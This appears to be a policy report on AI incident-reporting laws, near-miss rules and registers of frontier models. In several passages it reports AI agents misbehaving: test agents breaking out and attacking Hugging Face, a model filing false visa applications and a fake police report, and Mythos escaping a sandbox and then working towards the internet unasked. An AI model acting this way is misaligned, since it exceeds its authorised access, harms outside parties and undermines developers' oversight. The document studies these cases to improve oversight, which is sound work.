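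| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Unclear; OpenAI did notify EU authorities | Unclear; from Anthropic if the harm was serious | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, from OpenAI | Arguably, from Anthropic | Probably not |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, from OpenAI, if designated | Probably, from Anthropic, if designated | Possibly, from OpenAI, if the result showed a listed capability |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary, from OpenAI | Voluntary, from Anthropic | Voluntary, from whoever ran the test |

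At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, testified that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the state's four triggers require actual harm, and nobody had been killed or injured. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and Arnold and Llerena split it into three conditions. First, the model must use deception, which the agents may have done, depending on whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Second, the deception must not fall under the exemption for tests designed to provoke it. That exemption probably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. Third, and hardest to meet, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold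 and Llerena's reading fits the statute better because the exemption covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior".

The legal analysis also depends on facts that outsiders did not have. An official would have needed the kind of detail a report is meant to provide to know whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena therefore want reporting to depend on simpler signs: the event was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or exposed a security failure. They also want an agency to have the power to adjust this list. Legislators removed one such power from SB 53 before it passed, the attorney general's authority to make certain adjustments by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis.

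A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the state did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. That limit is reasonable for a stolen laptop or an ordinary intrusion, in which the company is the victim. But the intruders at Hugging Face were an AI developer's own agents, and no other trigger in the statute covers such an intrusion unless someone gets hurt.

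OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. That does not settle what Article 55 requires, because a company that could face a large fine may well notify when it is unsure. The Anthropic case raises a different doubt under the FRONTIER Act. If a model attacks a real company because someone set up the test wrongly, the developer can argue that the model did what it was told and that nobody lost control of it.

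OpenAI has since proposed a wider trigger for California. Developers would monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That wording fits the Hugging Face breach well but is a poorer fit for the incidents Anthropic reported in the autumn. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website in August, and another in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. A model had also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Nobody processed the applications, and the model did not compromise any government system.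 Because the visa form was open to anyone, there was no security control to get past. NIST's definition could cover both events, because its examples include unauthorised contact with outsiders.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that companies have a national security duty to report such incidents immediately. It named no penalty. It also set no threshold for reporting, so a developer cannot tell from the statement whether it must report an agent's stray email to a stranger.

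### Near misses and internal use

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other lesser events. The Forum is an industry body that represents companies that would have to file the reports, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its argument is about the severity of an event, not whether it happened inside the company.

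The Forum gives several reasons for a narrow duty. Too many minor reports would hide the serious ones. Companies would interpret a vague definition differently, so nobody could compare their reports. And if telling a competitor about a near miss created a legal duty to tell the government, companies would tell competitors less. Legislators could address this last problem by specifying that sharing information through a body like the Forum does not itself trigger a duty to report. The first two reasons support careful drafting as much as they support voluntary reporting.

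The Forum's own channel has operated since its members signed an agreement in March 2025. The Forum says the channel has led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures. As of May 2026, only member companies took part, and the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. It covers cases where a model exceeds its instructions only indirectly, as evidence that the model can act autonomously.

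The months after the Forum published its brief on 12 May 2026 were a hard test for voluntary disclosure. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but the public heard nothing until Hugging Face announced the July breach. In September Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident from May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI may have privately told other Forum members about some of this, but officials who relied on public statements would have learned of it months late. KQED points out that other developers' silence does not mean they had nothing to disclose.

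Practice in other industries supports both sides. Ortega finds that the US regimes for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research include near misses or other early signs of harm. Wei and Heim's wider comparison found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. A proposal that Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but would make reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. Under that proposal, reporting the Hugging Face breach would probably have been voluntary.

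A better rule may require reports of only some near misses. NIST's definition covers any event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which could include thousands of attempts that a filter blocked as designed. The AI Incident Reporting Act's narrower test leaves out events that the developer's own safeguards stopped, so the only near misses it covers are those in which the safeguards failed. The developer could still count the blocked attempts and share the count voluntarily.

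The case for including internal use is stronger. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their own best models before anyone else does, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. A rule that starts at public release would miss the period when the government knows least about a model. California and New York already include internal use, but they apply the same harm requirement to it.

In evaluations, testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If every success by a tester required a report, a developer could reduce its paperwork by testing less. The rule could instead require a report only when the behaviour goes beyond the test. KQED reports that in April 2026 a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos to get out of an isolated system and send a message back. Mythos did so, then worked towards reaching the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked it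 to do. The message was a test result and belongs in a periodic summary, but under this rule the developer would have to report the further steps.

### Whether near misses predict harm

Advocates of near-miss reporting often claim that near misses vastly outnumber harms and give warning of them. Both ideas go back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents to a worker, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers came to treat this ratio as a law. If the ratio were fixed, a factory that recorded 600 harmless accidents could expect two major injuries, and halving the harmless accidents would halve the major injuries.

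Later researchers have not been able to check the estimate because the original records are no longer available, as the safety engineer Fred Manuele found in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). He also disputed that fewer minor accidents mean proportionally fewer severe ones, because severe injuries often have different causes. The standard example is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people. An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, for a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

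A fixed ratio of near misses to harms is even less likely in AI, because the models change every few months. In AISI's simulation, the newer model attacked targets outside its task more than four times as often as the older one. A ratio measured on GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore not reliably predict the ratio for Astra.

Near misses can still give warning if they share a cause with the harm. Repeated attempts by agents to get outside their test environment are much better evidence of whether agents will break into another company than a thousand cases of an agent sending a message to the wrong colleague. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a breakout lasting months before they attacked Hugging Face. A report on the first escape could have prompted a regulator to ask what the agents might reach next. A few detailed reports on how far the agents got are more useful as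 a warning than a large total. Heinrich's critics therefore undermine the use of raw counts as forecasts, but not the case for collecting the reports.

### The cost of a broad trigger

Suppose developers' monitoring systems flag 10,000 events in a year, of which 50 are serious. A reporting rule catches 90% of the serious events and, by mistake, 5% of the others:

- serious events reported: 0.90 × 50 = 45
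- other events reported: 0.05 × 9,950 = 497.5
- total: about 543 reports, of which 45, or 8%, are serious

The rule wrongly includes only 5% of minor events, but there are so many of them that they make up more than 90% of reports. If better drafting reduced that 5% to 1%, the authority would receive about 145 reports, 31% of them about serious events. A strict rule that caught 60% of serious events and 0.1% of minor ones would produce 40 reports, 75% of them about serious events, but the authority would miss 20 serious events.

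At four hours a report, reading all 543 would take about 2,170 hours, a little more than one official's working year. That is a modest amount of work for finding 15 more serious events than the strict rule would. The objection to broad triggers becomes stronger as the number of reports grows. If flagged events increased a hundredfold in the same proportions, the authority would need more than a hundred officials just to read the reports.

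The calculation also assumes that developers apply the rule as written, but they may report more than it requires if they are punished mainly for failing to report. American banks, for example, must file a suspicious-activity report when they suspect that a transaction involves money laundering or certain other crimes. A bank that fails to report can face heavy penalties, whereas a bank that reports an innocent customer is largely protected from lawsuits. Banks are therefore safer filing when in doubt, and the US Treasury's financial crimes office received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

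In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explained how high fines for failing to report can make reports less useful. In his model, a bank sees signals about each transaction that the government cannot see, and decides which transactions to report. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate, and fines the bank if an unreported transaction turns out to be criminal. A moderate fine makes the bank monitor its customers and report suspicious transactions. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions that look less suspicious. At the extreme it reports everything, and the reports no longer help the government choose what to investigate because they don't show which transactions the bank found suspicious.

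The same thing would happen in the example if the developer feared a fine enough to report all 10,000 flagged events to the authority. Of the events it reported, 0.5% would be serious, the same proportion as in its own logs. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties give developers a reason to report defensively. California's smaller fines give large developers much less reason to do so, and perhaps too little reason to report at all.

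*Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, the banks' trade association, found that law enforcement followed up a median of about 4% of the banks' reports. This suggests that most reports go unused, but the figure understates their value because investigators can search the government's database without contacting the bank. A report that seems useless now may also help link two cases later.

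Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee would work badly for AI while there are few reports and officials are still learning what to look for. Arnold and Llerena instead suggest requiring only a short notice for a wide range of events, and more demanding disclosures for a narrow set. Developers could combine less urgent events in periodic reports. An authority could also require developers to rank their reports by severity, so that officials would still learn which events developers consider most serious even if they file defensively. There are also far fewer frontier developers than banks, so an official who suspects that a company is filing everything can call the company and ask.

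### Interacting agents and openly released models

All of these triggers depend on some developer knowing what its model did. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one company, which could reconstruct their actions afterwards. When agents from several companies interact, each company sees only what its own agents did and may find nothing wrong.

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident through one failure. They give the example of German petrol stations, where pricing programs reacted to one another and prices rose without anyone arranging it. Each program may have done its job correctly. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems reacting to one another helped wipe nearly a trillion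 dollars off share prices within minutes. Neither case involved today's AI agents, but agents that buy, sell and negotiate could interact in the same way.

A harm trigger can cover such events if it includes losses that build up over many small actions. Someone still has to report them, and the people best placed to notice are often outsiders, such as the operator of an exchange or a researcher who tracks prices. Fernández Ashman and colleagues found that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. Their proposal to add one is more practical than asking each developer to judge whether its agent contributed to a pattern the developer could not see.

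Reporting rules can also miss incidents involving openly released models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy on their own computers. If an agent built on that copy deletes a company's records, the developer may never find out, and a reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident would then never begin. Many open models also use too little training compute to fall under the state laws. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, and adapt its strategy as it spread. A threshold of 10^26 operations may not cover the models such a worm would use.

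Matias and Zhang would base the duty on how independently a system acts, where it operates and what tools it can use, and would extend reporting along the whole supply chain. The company that runs an agent would report what the agent did, the company that built it would explain its design, and the developer of the underlying model would hear about failures it could not observe. The duty would reach far more businesses than the few that train frontier models, including small ones with no safety staff. Policymakers could limit the burden by requiring full reports only from companies whose agents control money, machinery or sensitive records, and giving everyone else a simple voluntary form. The EU's Article 73 partly takes this approach by attaching the duty to high-risk uses. Once it applies, a company that sells recruitment software built on a small open model will have to report serious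 incidents, however little computation went into training the model.

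## Building a register of AI development

Officials can use a development register to look up the model behind an incident report. Its designers must decide what developers have to register and when, which details to require, how often developers must update them, and what happens if they don't comply.

### What to register, and when

A list of developers is the easiest register to keep. It gives officials a contact at each company but doesn't show how many frontier models the company has. With a list of models, officials can see when incidents at different companies involved the same model. A list of training runs gives earlier notice, although some runs fail and others produce several models. A list of computing clusters, which are groups of chips connected closely enough to work on one task, shows who could train a frontier model, including companies that haven't announced plans to do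 so. Developers can also register internal use by stating when their own staff or agents began working with a model and on what.

Models are hard to count. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI released it and that at least fifty models had the name by 2024. The paper proposes that developers register a family of models and describe only its most capable members in full. A new version would need a complete new entry if it exceeded the previous best by 20% in size, training compute or training data, or did markedly better on a test of a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would just add its name. For example, if the largest model in a family took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the developer would add only the name of a version that took 2.3 × 10^26, but would have to complete a full entry for one that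 took 2.5 × 10^26. Officials would have to measure the 20% from the last full entry. If developers could measure it from the previous version, they could double the training compute in five steps of 15% without completing a new entry.

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before its public release. Registering earlier would require developers to guess at test results and file entries for many experiments that nobody outside the company would ever use. The researchers acknowledge that a model could cause harm before release, for example through loss of control during testing, and that regulators of medicines and nuclear plants require registration much earlier.

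The cases of 2026 suggest that registering a model at release is too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, and a register that begins at release would not cover models still being tested. Registering in two steps would avoid most of the guesswork. Before a training run, the developer would file a short notice with its name, the planned training compute, the cluster and the start date, all of which it needs for its own planning. It would file the full entry before the model first did substantial work, inside or outside the company.

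McKernon and colleagues propose that the full entry include the developer's details, the model's size and training compute, the amount and origin of its training data, and a general description of its design and hardware. The developer would also describe its security measures, its monitoring after release, and the results of any tests it had run, and state whether it had published the weights. The proposal does not require any particular test, so the number of test results in an entry would depend on how much testing the developer chose to do.

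To use the register alongside incident reports, an official would need three more fields: the date of first internal use, the number of agent-hours in each quarter, and an identifier that also appears on the incident form. Without the identifier, the official might not notice that one company's "support assistant" and another's "filing tool" run on the same model. The official would need the agent-hours to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

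### Two proposals for a national registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) is a short commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, then worked with McKernon and colleagues on a much more detailed 2024 proposal.

| Choice | Carnegie commentary, 2023 | McKernon and colleagues, 2024 |
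|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Size and capabilities near or slightly above those of GPT-4 | Any one of: 10^26 operations; 10^14 tokens of training data; 10^12 active parameters; 10^23 operations and a dangerous speciality |
| Latest moment | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Before public release |
| Updates | Not specified | Twice a year |
| Who can read entries | Government, under a duty of confidentiality | Approved officials; the public can check only whether a model is on the register |
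| Penalties | Use of an unregistered model is unlawful; removal from the register for deceptive entries | Fines, preferably as a share of turnover; customers may use only registered models |
| Link to licensing | A foundation for later licences | Separate from any licence |

The four triggers of 2024 overlap. A common approximation of training compute is six times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) multiplied by the number of active parameters (the numbers a model uses to produce each token). A model that just reached both the data trigger and the size trigger would therefore take about 6 × 10^26 operations, which is above the compute trigger. The data and size triggers matter for models that have many parameters relative to their training data, or the reverse. For example, a model with 10^12 active parameters and only 10^13 training tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations,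 and its developer would have to register it because of its size alone. The lowest trigger, 10^23 operations, is for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

Both proposals would use customers to help enforce registration. Under the 2024 version, a phone maker that wanted to build a frontier model into its phones would first look up the model's identifier on a public page or check a digital certificate from the developer. If it used an unregistered qualifying model, it would pay a fine based on the scale of use and, for a large company, on turnover. McKernon and colleagues compare this to American employers' duty to check that their workers may legally work. The government would need fewer inspectors, because a developer that failed to register would lose its business customers. The proposal suggests that governments give customers six to twelve months to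 learn the rule, and does not recommend prosecuting individuals who chat with an unregistered model.

The rule would work less well where there is no ordinary sale. A model in internal use has no customers. Anyone can look up the name of an openly released model, but a company that has altered and renamed its copy may escape notice. Even in an ordinary sale, customers cannot measure training compute, so they would have to trust a developer that claimed its model was too small to register.

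### What governments have built or tried

| Register | Who or what enters it | What it collects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department's proposed rule, 2024 (never in force) | Training runs above 10^26 operations; clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second | Current activity and six-month plans; ownership and security of weights; test results | Smaller models; amount of use |
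| EU notification | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Clusters; most purely internal models; amount of use |
| EU high-risk database | High-risk systems, such as recruitment software | Provider, purpose, status, countries of sale | The underlying model and its training compute |
| China's filings | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people | Provider, field of use, self-assessment | Models that never reach the public |
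| New York's RAISE Portal | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Models, training compute and clusters, unless the state asks for them |
| Internal-use summaries in California and New York | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | A list of models in internal use; amount of use |

The American federal attempt came closest to a register of AI development itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the largest models and owners of large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that it needed the data to judge whether models could withstand cyberattacks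 and how easily foreign adversaries could misuse them. According to the law firm Covington, the bureau began with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to make the reports quarterly. A company would notify the bureau of any activity that meets the thresholds set out in Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, including activity planned for the next six months, and the bureau would send back questions. These would cover the ownership and protection of the model weights and the results of structured tests, according to Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024). AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) notes that companies with nothing to report would have to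 affirm that every quarter. This would let officials distinguish them from companies that forgot to file.

The six-month look-ahead mattered because a developer could start and finish training a frontier model between two quarterly filings. If the filings covered only past activity, officials would learn of the model after it was trained. A cluster at the proposed threshold is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, a realistic rate for training, the cluster performs 10^26 operations in 29 days.

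The bureau received conflicting advice on the rule. METR, which tests AI models, supported it because it would give the government more visibility (*Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce considered quarterly reports unjustified and asked for annual ones (*CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final*, 2024). IAPS, a policy institute, warned that even quarterly reports might miss a sudden breakthrough and asked for extra reports between them (*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*). McKernon and colleagues, who also discussed the rule, thought that unconditional quarterly filing would burden developers and show little more than twice-yearly updates.

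Much of this disagreement goes away if developers report important changes as they occur and otherwise confirm that the entry is still correct. A one-line confirmation each quarter takes very little work. An annual report would be a poor substitute, since a company could train a model, use it internally and replace it within the year.

None of this advice took effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule.

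In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The notification contains little information, but the developer must also keep technical documentation, including the training compute, which the AI Office can request. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, taking into account its abilities and number of users. The EU has a separate public database of high-risk systems, which McKernon and colleagues describe as mainly a contact directory. Two recruitment tools built on the same model would appear in it as unrelated products. Most providers will not have to enter their systems until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

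In China, a company whose algorithm can shape public opinion must register it within ten days of launch, according to McKernon and colleagues, who trace the system to rules announced in 2021 and extended over the next two years. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must also pass a security assessment. Because registration depends on public influence, the register can include a small chatbot with many users but omit a far more capable model in a laboratory.

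New York opened its RAISE Portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae reported, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or any other important fact changes.

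The statute lists no fields about models, but it requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so the state could probably add each model's name and training compute by changing its form. This would be the easiest improvement to make to any of these registers.

A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The public list may be the stronger incentive, since anyone can see who is missing. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers.

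Like California, New York collects summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The National Law Review reports that current guidance makes these due 30 days after each quarter ends. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, which California does not require. These summaries are the main routine filings in the US about models that the public cannot yet use. New York's new test centre at Binghamton University can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it will not supply the missing information about these models.

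### How a compute trigger ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in one year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. A model of the same ability trained two years from now would therefore be far below the American threshold and just above the European one, and one trained about a month later would be below both.

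The threefold figure is rough. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If it halves every 14 months, the model would still take 3 × 10^25 operations after two years. If it halves every 5 months, the model would take less than 4 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds.

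Developers have put more computation into their largest models, so the number of models above a fixed threshold can rise even as some dangerous ones fall below it. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the purpose of the register. Officials would have to raise it to follow only the handful of leading models. If they wanted to follow every model with a certain dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, they would have to lower it by about two-thirds a year, and would eventually register small companies and universities. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, so it suits only a register of leading models.

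Spending triggers become outdated even faster, because computation also gets cheaper. New York's law originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. If efficiency triples each year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation as the year before, matching a $100 million model costs about $6.6 million two years later. The original law partly addressed this by setting a threshold of only $5 million for distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one of similar ability. The final text has no separate trigger for distilled models.

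New York also replaced its spending test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Officials can check revenue in audited accounts, and efficiency gains don't affect it. But revenue doesn't measure what a company's models can do, so a laboratory that relies on investors' money could train one of the world's most capable models and never appear in New York's register.

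A model's capability comes closest to what officials want to know, but they would learn it only after training. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024). McKernon and colleagues accepted these thresholds as a stopgap because they considered the capability tests available in 2024 inadequate.

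A register can use both training compute and tested abilities to decide which models to include. Developers would have to file a notice before training if their planned compute exceeded a threshold. After training, they would also have to register any model that matched a registered one on an agreed test of dangerous abilities, however little compute it used. Developers of small models would need a cheap version of that test, or few would run it. Revenue is better suited to setting fees and fines than to deciding which models must be registered.

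### Checking entries against other records

A developer could leave out a model or understate its training compute. Officials who suspect this can check the entry against other companies' records, such as the cloud provider's bills if the developer rents its chips. At 40% of full speed, one H100 chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If a developer affirmed that it had trained nothing above the threshold, but its bills showed 150 million chip-hours for the quarter, it had enough computing for two such runs. It might instead have used those hours to answer customers' requests or run hundreds of small experiments. The bills therefore set an upper limit on training compute and give officials a reason to ask for the cluster's job logs.

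A developer that rents from three providers could spread its work so that no single provider sees a large run, and an authority would need all three sets of bills. Cloud companies also owe their customers confidentiality, so legislators would have to authorise the disclosure. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. It did not cover domestic customers.

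Records of chip sales can reveal clusters that developers own. *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, recommended a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware. If a manufacturer had sold a developer 300,000 chips and the developer had registered clusters with 200,000, officials could ask where the other 100,000 were. The developer might have stored some and resold others. The comparison becomes less reliable as chips are resold, unless buyers have to register resales too.

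Electricity use is a rougher check, but it is hard to hide. If each H100 chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a site with 100,000 of them draws about 140 megawatts. A developer that registered 20,000 chips at a site should need about 28 megawatts. If the utility supplies 140 megawatts, either the entry is wrong or the site is also powering something else. Electricity use cannot show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

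All of these records concern amounts of computing, so officials cannot use them to confirm that a developer described its test results honestly or listed every internal use of a model. To check those fields, officials depend on audits and on employees willing to speak. IAPS and Chaudhry both asked Commerce to give employees a way to report.

### Lessons from clinical-trial registers

Medicine has tried to solve a similar problem for decades. Companies and researchers who tested a drug could publish only the trials that went well, so a doctor who read the journals would overestimate the drug. In 1986 the cancer researcher John Simes compared published trials of ovarian cancer treatments with trials that researchers had registered in advance. The published trials showed a significant survival benefit from combination chemotherapy, but the registered ones did not. The US launched a public register,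 ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Pressure to register trials grew in 2004, when New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Turner and colleagues later measured how much was missing, using files from the US drug regulator, the FDA, that covered both published and unpublished trials. Of 74 trials, the FDA judged 38 positive, and researchers had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, researchers had left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as if they were positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive.

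The same could happen with AI if developers chose which models and test results to disclose. A register prevents this only if developers enter models and planned tests before they know the results, because otherwise they could enter only the ones with good results.

Registration of clinical trials rose when medical journals made it a condition of publication. In 2004, a group of leading journals announced that it would publish only trials that researchers had registered at the start. Between May and October 2005, as the policy took effect, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. This is the best evidence that McKernon and colleagues' third-party rule could work, because customers would have the same role under that rule as the journals had here. Customers may be less strict than journals, though, since they want the product.

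Getting sponsors to add results to their entries proved harder. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to report results within a year of completion and allows fines of $10,000 a day or more. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had reported results for 41% on time and for 64% at any point. The FDA had not fined anyone, and it did not issue its first formal notice of non-compliance until April 2021. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general checked 72 trials that were funded by the National Institutes of Health and due to report in 2019 and 2020, and found that about half had reported late or not at all.

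These figures suggest that New York's penalty of $1,000 a day will achieve little unless the state imposes it. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results because the public register showed which trials existed and when their results were due. Nobody outside government could do this with the confidential AI registers that Hadfield and McKernon propose. An authority could allow some of this scrutiny without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many entries each developer has, when updates were due, and when they arrived.

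### Objections to a register

Companies object most often to the burden, as the Chamber of Commerce did in 2024. The Commerce Department estimated that no more than 15 companies would meet its thresholds and that they would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. This is trivial for a company that can afford 100,000 advanced chips, but the objection becomes stronger if officials lower the threshold as AI development becomes more efficient, because the rules could then cover university laboratories. New York also divides the cost of running its scheme among the large developers. It has budgeted $10.4 million for this work, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If ten developers shared that sum equally, each would pay about $1 million.

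Hackers or rivals could also obtain the entries, and a register that described every frontier model's design, security and dangerous abilities would attract both. The best protection is to collect less. Hadfield and colleagues would leave the models and their training data with the developers, and McKernon and colleagues ask for only a high-level description of a model's design. To link incidents to models, an official needs a name, a date, an amount of computation and a measure of use, which would be of little value to a thief.

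Critics also fear that registration is a step towards licensing, in which developers would need permission to train or release a model. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but the policies they list as ones it could support include licences, mandatory off switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need for it. Their version is already close to licensing, because it would make using unregistered models illegal, so the authority could take a model off the market by striking it off the register.

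The fear that a register will become a licensing scheme is reasonable, but legislators can limit the risk in the text of the law. The risk depends on whether an official may refuse an entry. New York forbids large developers to operate without a filed statement, but its statute gives the office receiving the statements no grounds for rejecting a complete one. The Chinese regulator's assessment of generative AI services is much more like a licence, because a service that fails it cannot launch. A law could provide that an entry takes effect as soon as the developer files it, and that only a court may order a model's removal. A later legislature could still add a licensing requirement, but it could also do that without a register, and would then know less about the companies it was licensing.

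## Protecting confidential information and the people who report

A register entry can leave out sensitive details, but an incident report has to explain what went wrong and why, which often means including information the company has good reason to keep secret. The company will write as little as it can if the law protects none of that information, but nobody outside government will learn from the report if the law keeps all of it confidential.

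### Four reasons for secrecy

A full report on the agent that deleted a company's customer records could contain four kinds of sensitive information, and each needs its own safeguard.

| Reason for secrecy | What the report might contain | Remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How the developer trained the model | Restricted access: officials read it, and the public version omits it | A company may call an embarrassing failure a trade secret |
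| Details that would help attackers | A weakness in other companies' copies of the agent | Delayed release, until developers have fixed it | Some weaknesses have no complete fix |
| Personal data | Customers' names and orders | Redaction | An unusual case can identify a person without a name |
| Legal exposure | An engineer's admission that the team had seen the fault in testing | Limits on the use of the report in court | The company's own emails may show the same thing |

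Different risks need different protections. Redacting names protects customers, limiting the use of reports in court protects companies that fear lawsuits, and delaying publication gives companies time to fix a flaw before attackers can read about it. Delay works best for ordinary software vulnerabilities because, as Wei and Heim note, companies can often patch these, while a safety flaw in a model may be harder to correct. If no fix is expected, the authority can send the details privately to the companies that run the AI agent so they can at least restrict what it does.

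SB 53 has a useful rule on redaction, although it applies to the documents developers publish, not their incident reports. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, and an official can later check whether the reason was genuine.

Legal exposure is the hardest of the four to deal with because the facts that help prevent the next incident can also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). US aviation has dealt with this conflict for 50 years.

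### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

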